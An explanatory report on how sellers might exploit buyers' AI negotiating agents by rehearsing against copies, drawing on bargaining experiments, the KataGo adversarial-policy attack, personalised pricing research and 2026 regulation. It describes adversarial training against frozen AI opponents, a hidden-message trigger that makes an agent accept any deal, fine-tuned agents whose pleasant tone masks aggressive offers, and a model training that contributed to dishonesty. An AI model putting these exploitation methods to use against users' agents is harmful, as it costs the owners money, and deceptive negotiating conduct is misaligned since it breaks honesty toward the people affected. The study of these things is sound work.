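Two lines show why choosing the plan that does best against the copy can cost twice that. Write *C*(π) for a plan's value against the copy, *R*(π) for its value against the real agent, π̂ for the plan that is best against the copy, and π\* for the plan that is best in reality. Then:

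*R*(π̂) ≥ *C*(π̂) − *E* ≥ *C*(π\*) − *E*

*C*(π\*) − *E* ≥ *R*(π\*) − 2*E*

The loss is therefore at most 2*E*, which is the $12 found earlier for five replies with an error of 0.02 each.

Liu and colleagues justify their smaller bound, *E*, by the fact that taking a maximum cannot enlarge a difference. This shows only that the best score against the copy is within *E* of the best score in reality, not how much the chosen plan actually earns.

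A case with one reply shows that the printed bound can fail. Suppose a seller can word a demand for $90 in two ways, and earns $50 if the agent accepts. The real agent accepts the first wording 50% of the time and the second 53.9% of the time. The copy accepts them 52% and 51.9% of the time, so each of its acceptance rates is off by 0.02. The seller chooses the first wording because the copy accepts it more often, which lowers its expected earnings by 3.9% of $50, or $1.95. The printed bound limits the loss to 2% of the $60 surplus, or $1.20, while the corrected bound allows $2.40.

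Neither version of the bound helps a seller who gives the copy the wrong limit. If the copy has a $100 limit and accepts $90 in 70% of runs, while the real agent has an $80 limit and never accepts $90, the error at that reply is at least 0.70. Twice that error is more than the largest possible gain, so the bound rules nothing out. The bound is useful only when the copy's instructions are nearly the same as the real agent's.

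### Updates, hidden training and memory

A developer's update can change how an agent bargains. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 captured 53% of the surplus and its successor GPT-5.5 captured 61%, a difference of $4.50 on a $60 surplus. In a case cited by Li and Shi, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, found that this contributed to dishonesty, and dropped the training for Opus 4.8. The newer model was more honest but worse at negotiating good deals. A seller whose records come from an older version would have to run copies of the new one.

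An owner can also fine-tune an open-weight model in private, so that the public weights no longer match the agent's. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to earn more as a buyer and tested it against an untrained seller. In the condition it had trained on, where the buyer knew both limits, the price fell by about 45% of the surplus, which would be $27 in the running example. A seller rehearsing against the public weights would not predict this drop. Training the model as a seller instead raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training algorithm.

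The agent's tone may not reveal such training. In one example from the study, a model trained to play both roles sent almost the same bland, pleasant messages as the original but made offers beyond the other side's limit. A seller checking its copy's accuracy should therefore compare offers as well as wording. If every version the seller has tried would be very unlikely to make the real agent's offers, the seller has reason to distrust all of them.

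Even a copy with the same weights can mispredict the agent because it lacks the agent's memory. The seller can give the copy everything the two sides have said to each other, but not the agent's private notes or search results. If the buyer's agent has a quote of $65 from another shop, it may refuse $70 even though its limit is $100, while a copy without the quote would accept. Repeated dealings reduce this problem somewhat. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the opponents remembered earlier negotiations and changed their behaviour, yet the model imitating them became better at identifying the most profitable message as the shared history grew.

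## Experiments on optimising against a fixed AI opponent

A seller whose model practises against a copy of the buyer's AI negotiator may get a better deal for two reasons. The practice can make the model better at bargaining in general, and it can teach the model to exploit patterns specific to that negotiator. Practice against any competent model can build general skill, but exploiting those patterns requires a copy of the negotiator or long experience with it.

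To separate the two, a researcher would tune one set of offers on the negotiator's own model and another set on a different model, with equal effort, and then try both on the negotiator. The gain from having the copy would be

(result of offers tuned on the copy) − (result of offers tuned on the other model).

The bargaining experiments that come closest measure only one of these two results, so their evidence about copies is indirect.

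In theory, the gain could be nearly the whole surplus. Liu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of negotiating, there is some opponent against which it earns almost nothing, although a strategy designed for that opponent would earn everything. Their proof uses an opponent that accepts any deal that leaves it no worse off, provided the proposal includes a particular message, and refuses everything else. A buyer's agent like this would pay $99 to a seller who knew the message. Training can accidentally leave weaknesses of this kind, even though nobody would design such an agent on purpose.

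### A precedent in Go

The best-known case is an attack on KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a frozen version of KataGo. The attacking program planned its moves by running KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mostly by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. The attacking program was otherwise a weak player that human amateurs could beat.

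Against other strong Go programs, the same attacking program won only a few per cent of its games, so most of its success depended on having trained against KataGo itself. But human experts learned the strategy behind the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to defend KataGo: training it on positions from the earlier attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

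Go is a favourable case for the attacker, because both players see the whole board and the frozen program has no private instructions. An AI negotiator has hidden limits and can always refuse a deal, which caps what a counterparty can gain by tricking it.

### A buyer trained against a frozen seller

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports the nearest equivalent in bargaining. The buyer and the seller both began as the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and only the buyer's weights changed in training. The buyer corresponds to the counterparty and the frozen seller to the AI negotiator. In the main test, the seller's prompt differed from the one used in training only in the product and its cost, so the buyer had trained against something very close to an exact copy of the seller it faced.

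The researchers then tested the buyer on 128 new products, first against the frozen seller and then against GPT-5.4, which it had never negotiated with. They used the same reward as in training, which is the buyer's share of the surplus, or −1 if the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format.

| Buyer | Reward against the frozen seller | Reward against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
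| Trained Qwen3 30B | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 with reasoning | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 30B before training | 0.01 | −0.27 |

On a $60 surplus, a reward of 0.77 is worth about $46 and a reward of 0.40 about $24. (The study also lists each buyer's share of the surplus separately, but those figures seem to cover only completed deals in one test and all negotiations in the other, so the rewards are the safer comparison.)

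The trained buyer kept its relative lead over other buyers when GPT-5.4 replaced the frozen seller, which suggests that it hadn't mainly learned the frozen seller's quirks. It earned 1.9 times as much as GPT-5.4 did as a buyer against the frozen seller, and 2.2 times as much against the new one. Its lead over DeepSeek grew from 2.4 times to 3.3 times. But its absolute lead over GPT-5.4 fell from 0.36 to 0.23 of the surplus, or from about $22 to $14 on a $60 surplus. The ratio is the fairer measure because GPT-5.4 is a tougher seller and left every buyer with less, but the results don't rule out some fitting to the frozen seller.

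The share of negotiations that ended in a deal is a better clue. Against the frozen seller, the trained buyer closed 92% of its negotiations, about as many as the three other buyers in the table that reasoned before answering but had no special training. Against GPT-5.4, those three still closed between 91% and 93%, while the trained buyer dropped to 75%. It had apparently learned how far it could push the frozen seller, then pushed GPT-5.4, which yielded less, too far. If it had closed 92% of its negotiations with GPT-5.4 on the same average terms, its reward would have been about 0.50 instead of 0.41, a difference of around $5.50 on a $60 surplus. That difference is a rough estimate of what rehearsing against the right model might add. It could be too high, because winning back the lost deals would probably have required offers more generous to the seller, or too low, because a buyer trained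 on GPT-5.4 might have found weaknesses that this one missed.

Some of the improvement over the untrained model came from avoiding budget penalties rather than from better bargaining. The untrained buyer went over its budget in 32% of negotiations against GPT-5.4, and the penalties lowered its reward by about 0.32. Excluding budget penalties, training raised the reward by about 0.65 against the frozen seller and 0.36 against GPT-5.4.

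The researchers also kept the seller's weights fixed and added a sentence or two to its prompt. The trained buyer reached 0.70 against a seller told to plead desperately for a higher price, 0.50 against one told to insult and threaten, and 0.12 against one told to refuse almost every offer. A short instruction could therefore reduce the buyer's result more than a change of model did, so a counterparty that has the right weights but guesses the owner's instructions wrongly may do badly.

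This result comes from only one trained buyer and one unfamiliar seller. A buyer trained on GPT-5.4 and then tested against both sellers would have completed the comparison.

### A seller trained against frozen buyers

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, which shares some authors with the earlier study, reverses the roles. A Qwen3 seller practised against three frozen buyers, all running a version of the buyer trained in that study. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer. In every negotiation, one buyer had a low budget, one a middling budget and one a budget at or above the list price. The seller did not know which was which, and all three opened at 25–30% of the list price.

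Training raised the seller's reward from −0.15 to 0.58, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1. The reward is the profit as a share of the gap between cost and list price, again with a penalty for breaking the rules. The trained seller made 99.5% of its deals with the richest buyer, compared with 38% for GPT-5.1, even though GPT-5.1 talked to more of the buyers.

In one transcript, the item had a list price of $34.99 and cost the seller $18.75. The trained seller told each buyer in turn that it wanted the full list price, and watched which buyers raised their offers. One buyer went from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The untrained seller, selling the same product, talked to only one buyer and sold for $19.

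Holding out at the list price works well if a buyer can always afford it, which was true in every training negotiation, so the seller may have learned the rules of the exercise as much as the buyers' habits. In a second test, the researchers used five buyers, drew their budgets at random from a wide range, let them choose their own opening offers and allowed nine messages. The trained seller scored 0.54 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.40, so the lead fell from 0.46 to 0.14.

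The researchers attribute the narrowing largely to the opening offers. In the new test, the richest buyer made the highest opening offer 64% of the time, so an untrained seller could do fairly well by following that offer. This explanation is plausible, but several conditions changed at once. The new buyers also came from three stages of the same training run as the old one. Because they were closely related to the model the seller had practised on, the test gives little evidence of how the seller would do against an unrelated model.

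### Practice that did not pay

Access to a fixed opponent does not guarantee any gain. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first imitated transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself, then practised by reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1. The researchers tested the models after each stage against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, another OpenAI model that was not used in training.

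The table shows how much of the surplus the 8-billion-parameter model kept as a buyer when it reached a deal.

| Stage | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 11% |
| After imitation | 41% | 36% |
| After practice against GPT-4.1 | 20% | 12% |

Practice against GPT-4.1 erased the models' gains from imitation, even when they negotiated against GPT-4.1 itself. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which gave up to 1.5 points for well-formed and consistent moves and up to 1 point for the share of the surplus. A model got no surplus points whether it walked away from a bad deal or accepted a loss. It could earn them only by closing a deal, so the models learned to close deals. The larger model's agreement rate as the seller rose from 49% to 99% against GPT-4.1 and from 41% to 96% against o3-mini.

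Even this habit was not specific to the practice opponent, and neither was the benefit of imitation. For the buyer in the table, imitation helped more against o3-mini than against GPT-4.1. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a buyer that learned by imitation from negotiations with GPT and Gemini models also beat its baseline against a DeepSeek seller it had never faced.

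Rehearsing against copies of an agent can also leave out the rest of the market. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in which one agent had trained only on isolated, one-to-one negotiations. Its rate of successful matches collapsed once rival agents competed with it for scarce demand. A version trained alongside rivals avoided this collapse but failed because some of its inputs took different values in the tournament than in training. A seller who has perfected a $95 offer on copies of the buyer's agent may lose the sale to a shop asking $80, because the rehearsal included no competing sellers.

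### Simulating the opponent with a different model

For comparison, Liu and colleagues' search method drafts several messages and tests each one against a simulated opponent. It shows what a counterparty can gain when the simulation uses a different model from the one the real opponent uses.

In the haggling game, the item costs the seller $43 and the buyer can pay $63. The opponent in the main tests was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The searching agent normally simulated the opponent with its own model, so a Claude agent predicted Gemini's replies with Claude. When Gemini played both sides, the researchers switched the simulator to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to avoid the bias of an agent modelling itself. None of the reported gains therefore came from running an exact copy of the opponent.

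The table compares two ways of choosing among drafts. In one, a model reads them and picks the most promising, and in the other, the agent plays them out against the simulated opponent. Each figure is the improvement over answering directly. The paper gives no unit, but with only $20 to divide, the figures are much more likely to be percentages of the surplus than dollars.

| Searching agent | Role | Model picks a draft | Agent plays drafts out |
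|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Buyer | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Seller | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3 | Buyer | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3 | Seller | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | Buyer | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | Seller | +10.6 | +14.7 |

The margins of error are about 1.5 to 3 points, so Claude's gains are hard to distinguish from noise. Sellers got most of their benefit without simulating the opponent. Simulation helped buyers more, adding 2 to 7 points to their gain from picking a draft.

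Simulation also worked better when the drafts were varied, since even a better simulator can't help if none of the drafts is good. When the agent sampled its drafts independently instead of basing each on a different strategy, the Qwen3 seller's gain from simulation fell from 18.5 to 11.6, and the Llama seller did slightly worse than with no search.

Liu and colleagues also had Gemini search against Claude, Qwen and Llama opponents. It gained 5.4 to 6.9 points as a buyer and 4.1 to 5.2 as a seller. The similar gains across three unrelated opponents suggest that looking ahead is useful in itself, even with only a rough idea of who the opponent is.

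One check came very close to testing an exact copy. To see how much the simulator improved with experience, the researchers also ranked the drafts by playing them out against the actual opponent, then counted how often the simulator had picked the same best draft. The check did not measure how much more the agent would have earned by always sending the draft that did best against the actual opponent than it earned using the simulator. That difference would have been almost exactly the value of a copy.

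The stand-in's prompt also gave it a bias that a copy wouldn't need, telling it to assume the best outcome for the searching agent whenever it was unsure how the opponent would respond. Over many negotiations, this encourages the agent to try bold offers and learn from the refusals, but in a single sale it would make a $95 demand look safer than it is.

### Advantages that need no copy

If most language models share the same weaknesses, a counterparty can exploit them without knowing which model it faces. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, looks for such weaknesses in auctions, markets and public goods games, where players decide how much to pay towards something everyone shares. The researchers compared the models' results with the equilibrium they calculated for these games, and also set the models against rational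 and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much and were swayed by opening numbers and pressure, all weaknesses that hard bargainers commonly target. However, the games are simpler than haggling in free text, and a model that departs from equilibrium loses money only if the other side takes advantage of it.

In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran before their training experiments, five models played each other as buyer and seller in 15,000 negotiations. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles, without a copy of any opponent to practise on. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then came down fast enough to close 96% of the possible deals. It took 88% of the surplus when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, and 68% when selling to another instance of o3. The trained buyer in the reinforcement-learning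 study learned much the same tactic, an extreme opening followed by measured concessions, which is another reason to think that most of what it learned was general.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* measured the value of general negotiating skill in trades of real goods. The company ran its staff marketplace four times in parallel in December 2025. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were about 12 to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

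Agents chose their own trading partners, so some of the difference may come from choosing better deals rather than haggling better. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

The participants hardly noticed any of this. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. They could see the outcomes of all four runs when they made these judgements. But an owner whose agent has paid $95 to a seller with a copy of that agent sees one price and has nothing to compare it with, so complaints from owners are unlikely to reveal the practice.

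All of these agents came from one company, but when models come from different companies, the stronger one does not always win. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' top models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. Swapping which company's model sold and which bought moved the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. Within OpenAI's range, the stronger model did do better. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 37.9% and the weaker GPT-5-mini kept 35.2%. Because results depend this much on the opponent, a negotiator might gain by tuning its offers to a particular model, although none of these agents did so.

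### Knowledge without search

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that accurate knowledge of the other side can fail to benefit the agent that has it. Two agents running a large Qwen3 model negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other's top priorities. The researchers ran 100 trials per condition and scored each agent's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract).

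| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance, but there is no sign of the gain an informed seller should make.

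In their written reasoning, the agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. They then used this information to move towards what the other side wanted, without asking for enough in return. The final price was much more closely related to the first price anyone named than to how much either side cared about price. Making the agents write down what they would give and ask for before each offer did not help, and among informed agents it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%.

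This fits the earlier finding by Miceli-Barone and colleagues that sellers who knew both limits still let buyers keep most of the surplus. A copy of the buyer's model can still be useful to such a seller, who can find the most profitable offer by trial without having to reason well about the buyer's priorities. Cosentino and colleagues suggest that better negotiators will need explicit search over sequences of offers and training on whole negotiations. A counterparty that can run the other side's model is unusually well placed to do both.

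## Personalised pricing as a precedent

Running copies of a buyer's agent is new, but sellers have long tried to work out what each customer would pay and to charge accordingly. Economists have tested such personalised pricing in the field, advertising exchanges have used a version of it against automated bidders, and lawmakers have begun to restrict it.

### Three kinds of price discrimination

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for the same product when they cost the same to serve. Economists distinguish three kinds:

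- In first-degree, or perfect, price discrimination, the seller charges each customer exactly that customer's limit.
- In second-degree price discrimination, the seller offers everyone the same menu and lets customers sort themselves, for example by charging more for fast delivery or less per unit for large orders.
- In third-degree price discrimination, the seller charges different prices to groups it can tell apart, such as students and pensioners.

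In the running example, suppose the agent accepts any price up to its owner's limit. A seller who knows the limit is $100 charges $100 and takes the whole $60 surplus. (If the agent insists on gaining something, the seller charges $99.) A seller with less information might offer two-week delivery for $70 and next-day delivery for $95, or charge students $70 and everyone else $90.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) classify personalised pricing as an extreme form of third-degree discrimination, in which the seller sets a separate price for each combination of customer characteristics it can observe. The seller still has to estimate what each customer would pay, so the price is too high for some customers and lower than it could have been for others.

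Suppose the seller knows only that buyers' limits are spread evenly between $50 and $110. The expected profit from a single price *p* of at least $50 is (*p* − 40)(110 − *p*)/60, which is largest at $75. Now suppose personal data lets the seller sort buyers into three bands, with limits of $50–70, $70–90 and $90–110. The same calculation for each band gives prices of $55, $70 and $90. The table shows the effect on three buyers.

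| Buyer's limit | One price for everyone | One price per band | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $75, no purchase | $55, buyer gains $5 | $60, buyer gains $0 |
| $80 | $75, buyer gains $5 | $70, buyer gains $10 | $80, buyer gains $0 |
| $100 | $75, buyer gains $25 | $90, buyer gains $10 | $100, buyer gains $0 |

Sorting buyers into bands lowers the price for everyone in the lower two bands. But buyers in the top band each pay $15 more, which outweighs what the others gain, so the average gain per buyer falls from $10.21 to $8.54. The seller's average profit rises from $20.42 to $30.42, and would reach $40 if the seller knew each buyer's exact limit. The buyers with limits of $60 and $80 therefore do best when the seller knows their band but not their exact limit.

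### A field experiment with personalised prices

Dubé and Misra found the same pattern at ZipRecruiter, which charges employers a monthly subscription for access to suitable job applicants. Its standard price for small employers in 2015 was $99 a month.

In August and September of that year, ZipRecruiter showed each of 7,867 new small employers one of ten prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 reduced sign-ups by only a quarter. Before seeing the price, each employer had filled in a form about the company and the job, including location, type of work and benefits. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of these answers into 133 yes-or-no variables and estimated how the chance of subscribing depended on them and on the price. They calculated that the best single price was $327 and that the best price for each employer ranged from $126 to $6,292.

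The table gives their predictions per employer who reached the payment page. An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing to serve, so revenue is close to profit. Customer surplus is the value employers get from the service minus what they pay.

| Pricing | Revenue | Customer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalised | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalised, capped at $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

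Personalised pricing earned 19% more than the best single price and left customers with 25% less surplus. A price cap, which ZipRecruiter's managers wanted, reduced the extra revenue to 8% and the loss of surplus to 2%. Most of the harm to customers came from the very high prices that the cap removed.

A second experiment that autumn tested the method on about 5,300 new employers. ZipRecruiter charged each one $99, $249 or a personalised price of at most $499, and earned $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59 per employer respectively. Personalised pricing earned 10% more than the $249 price, although the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.069). The results closely matched the model's predictions for those prices. But ZipRecruiter never charged $327 or any price above $499, so the 19% figure remains a prediction.

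According to the model, 63% of employers would get a personalised price below $327. These employers tended to be small companies and companies hiring part-time staff. Larger companies that offered full-time jobs with good benefits tended to pay more, and some of them lost so much that total customer surplus fell. Whether this is a bad trade depends on how much weight one gives to equality. Dubé and Misra also averaged the surplus in two ways that give more weight to customers who have little of it, and personalised pricing did better than the best single price by both measures.

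These 63% gain only compared with a price that ZipRecruiter had not been charging. Every personalised price in the first sample was above the $99 the company then charged. Shortly after the first experiment, it raised its standard price to $249. Compared with that price, the capped personalised prices lowered total customer surplus by 11%.

The customers who gained also did so partly because ZipRecruiter couldn't tell exactly how high their limits were. An employer with a low estimated limit got a low price and often kept some surplus. Even with all 133 variables, personalised pricing earned only 30% of what perfect price discrimination would have. A seller that runs a copy of the buyer's agent can remove much of its uncertainty about the buyer, at least about which prices an agent with a given limit accepts. The 63% figure is therefore weak evidence that most owners would benefit if sellers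 ran copies of their agents.

However, Dubé and Misra calculated prices for 62 combinations of the available data and found that forbidding ZipRecruiter to use a variable sometimes made its customers worse off. For example, customers lost almost $1 more on average when prices depended only on job benefits than when they also depended on the type of company and the number of vacancies. But all 62 combinations left customers with less surplus than the best single price did, and the most favourable left them with 87% as much.

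Employers could have lowered their prices by lying on the form. Dubé and Misra argue that few would have done so, because ZipRecruiter used the same answers to find suitable applicants, published no price list, and combined too many variables for an employer to guess which answers would lower the price. The owner of an AI agent has a similar reason to describe their needs honestly, since a false description would lead to worse purchases. Advertisers who bid repeatedly for the same kind of item can mislead the seller more easily.

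### Reserve prices in advertising auctions

When someone opens a web page, an advertising exchange may auction the space on it before the page finishes loading. In the auctions Amin and colleagues describe, the exchange sends the bidders' servers details of the page and the visitor, along with a reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is greater.

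Many of these auctions have only one bidder, so the reserve price is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The same advertiser may want thousands of ad spaces a day, so the seller can learn from its earlier bids.

A single honest bid can reveal a bidder's limit. Suppose an advertiser would pay up to $100 for a batch of advertising space and the reserve price is $40. In a one-off auction, the advertiser should bid $100, because its bid determines only whether it wins, while the price depends on the other bids and the reserve. If nobody else bids, it pays $40 and gains $60. But the seller has seen the $100 bid and can raise the next reserve price to $95, so the advertiser would gain only $5 by bidding $100 again.

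Google ran a programme of this kind, Reserve Price Optimization, on its AdX exchange. The rival exchange OpenX (2025) mentions it in a lawsuit that accuses Google of anticompetitive conduct and of running an unfair auction.

These auctions are a closer precedent for copied negotiators than ZipRecruiter's prices, because software decides on both sides and the seller learns from each buyer's own decisions. Bidders have also had reason to develop defences. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) surveys the research and shows that bidders who plan ahead can manipulate repeated auctions to their advantage, including by getting the seller to lower reserve prices.

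### Why a patient buyer refuses good prices

In the simplest case, a seller with a cost of $40 per item meets the same buyer twice, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $100 or $65. The buyer knows how the seller sets prices and accepts whenever accepting is at least as good as refusing.

If the seller ignores the buyer's first answer, it should ask $100 both times. It then earns $60 half the time, or $30 per sale on average, compared with $25 from asking $65. Over two sales it expects to earn $60.

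A seller that learns from the first answer also starts at $100. It asks $100 again if the buyer accepts and $65 if the buyer refuses. This works well against a buyer who thinks only about the current sale. The seller earns $120 from a buyer with a $100 limit and $25 from a buyer with a $65 limit, an average of $72.50.

But a patient buyer with a $100 limit will refuse the first offer. Accepting $100 gains them nothing today and leads to the same price tomorrow, while refusing leads to a price of $65 and a gain of $35. The seller now earns only $25 from either buyer. To make the first sale to the buyer with the $100 limit, it would have to ask $65 straight away, which gives that buyer the same $35 gain. Both kinds of buyer accept that price, so the seller learns nothing from the answer. It earns $25 on the first sale and an average of $30 on the second, where it asks $100. The total of $55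 is less than the $60 it would earn by ignoring what the buyer did.

The result depends on how patient the buyer is. If a dollar gained tomorrow is worth δ dollars to the buyer today, the buyer with the $100 limit accepts a first price of 100 − 35δ dollars. This is above $65 when δ is below 1, so the other buyer still refuses and the seller still learns the limit. The seller earns an average of 72.50 − 17.50δ dollars, which is more than $60 only when δ is below about 0.71.

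Amin and colleagues credit earlier economists, including Acquisti and Varian in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (2005), with the general result that a seller cannot gain by basing prices on buyers' past behaviour if the buyers look ahead and can respond strategically. That work assumed that the seller already knew how buyers' limits were distributed. Amin and colleagues extended the analysis to a seller who has to learn this distribution from sales.

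In their model, the seller announces a pricing rule and the buyer chooses the best response to it. They compare the seller's revenue with what it would have earned by charging an honest buyer the best fixed price. They measure the buyer's patience by adding up the weights the buyer gives to each sale. The total is 1,000 for a buyer who cares equally about 1,000 sales, and smaller for a less patient buyer.

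Whatever rule the seller uses, some buyers will cost it at least one twelfth of this total, multiplied by the highest possible price. Over 1,000 equally important sales, that is about 83 times the highest price. The loss grows in proportion to the number of sales, so the seller never learns enough to stop losing money.

Against a less patient buyer, the seller can do better by limiting what the buyer gains from deception. Amin and colleagues propose two rules:

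- For a buyer with a fixed limit, the seller starts at the highest price, lowers it slightly after each refusal and never raises it. Accepting an offer therefore never leads to a higher price later.
- For a buyer whose limit varies from sale to sale, the seller alternates between testing several prices and charging the one that earned most in the test. During a long test, a buyer who pretends to have a low limit has to turn down many good offers.

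Bidders behave strategically in practice. Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky that found evidence of strategic bidding in search advertising auctions, where it reduced the seller's revenue.

Later research studies the problem from the buyer's side. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) proposes bidding strategies for buyers when sellers can use their early bids to set later prices. The strategies also let a buyer calculate the cost of revealing how much it values the goods. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) studies bidders that use learning algorithms to adjust their bids after each auction. The goal is to design algorithms that limit how much revenue a strategic auctioneer can extract. An AI negotiator faces a similar problem when the other side knows its habits.

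### How a copy differs from a customer's history

ZipRecruiter had to show real prices to thousands of employers before it could estimate what any one of them would pay. A seller with a copy of a buyer's agent can test offers on it directly, and under favourable conditions the tests cost only a few cents. But the copy does not contain the buyer's price limit, which personal data helps a seller estimate.

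The two methods therefore work well together. A seller could use a customer's purchase history to estimate that the customer will pay at most about $100, give that figure to copies of the customer's agent, and find the highest price they accept and the wording that best persuades them. The seller could then refine the estimate using what the agent says in the live negotiation. In a post for the Consumer Federation of America, *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, Ben Winters calls AI agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing" because they get more data, trust and access.

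Strategic refusal is much less useful when the seller can probe copies privately, because a copy that expects only one sale has no reason to refuse $99. The seller can then use what it learns in a real series of sales. Refusal can still help if the real agent refuses anyway and the seller believes it will keep refusing, but it no longer hides what the agent would accept in a single sale.

The number of sales matters too. An advertiser can lose a few auctions today and recover the cost over thousands of later ones. An owner who wants to buy one item has no later price to influence, so refusing $99 costs them a dollar. The closest equivalent to the repeat bidder is the group of owners whose agents run the same model, because the seller faces the same trained behaviour in every sale. If all their agents refused high prices, sellers would have reason to ask less. But one owner would lose a purchase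 with each refusal while most of the benefit went to others, so individual owners have little incentive to tell their agents to refuse. A developer could coordinate them by training the model to refuse high prices.

A large single deal also gives the seller more reason to search. One advertising space is usually worth too little to justify spending a dollar on rehearsal. The $5,200 estimated earlier for a frozen copy's replies during training would be about 0.5% of the surplus in a contract with a $1 million surplus.

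### The law in late 2026

US regulators have studied personalised pricing, often called surveillance pricing, for several years. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, voted 5–0 to demand information from surveillance-pricing intermediaries, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In October 2026 it opened a second inquiry and sent orders to nine large companies (FTC, 2026). *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) names Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target among the recipients. It notes that many people suspect grocery stores, ride-sharing companies and airlines of using the practice widely, but that public evidence is limited.

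Between the two inquiries, the FTC published a draft policy, the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). The FTC states that Congress has not given it the power to ban the practice outright, but it can act against unfair or deceptive conduct. It wants sellers to disclose when a price depends on consumers' personal data, on what basis, and which types of data they used, if consumers would reasonably expect the price not to depend on that data. It also concludes from the limited research that consumers are less likely to benefit as personalised pricing becomes more sophisticated. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment on the draft.

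New York State already requires a seller that sets a price by algorithm using a consumer's personal data to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", according to the text published by the State Senate. The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* reports that a federal court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge. According to Romano Law, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation, but consumers cannot sue under the law.

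Several other places have gone further by choosing bans. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026), an article from the privacy site anoni.net, describes the most recent one in detail. The table combines its account with Smalley's and shows the position as of mid-November 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York State disclosure law | In force | Requires a notice |
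| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey laws | Enacted | Ban |
| Seattle law | Signed in October 2026 | Ban |
| New York City bill | Passed 44–5 on 12 November, awaiting the mayor's signature | Ban, one year after becoming law |
| New York State bill | Passed in June, awaiting the governor's signature | Ban |
| FTC policy statement | Draft | Disclosure where consumers don't expect personalised prices |

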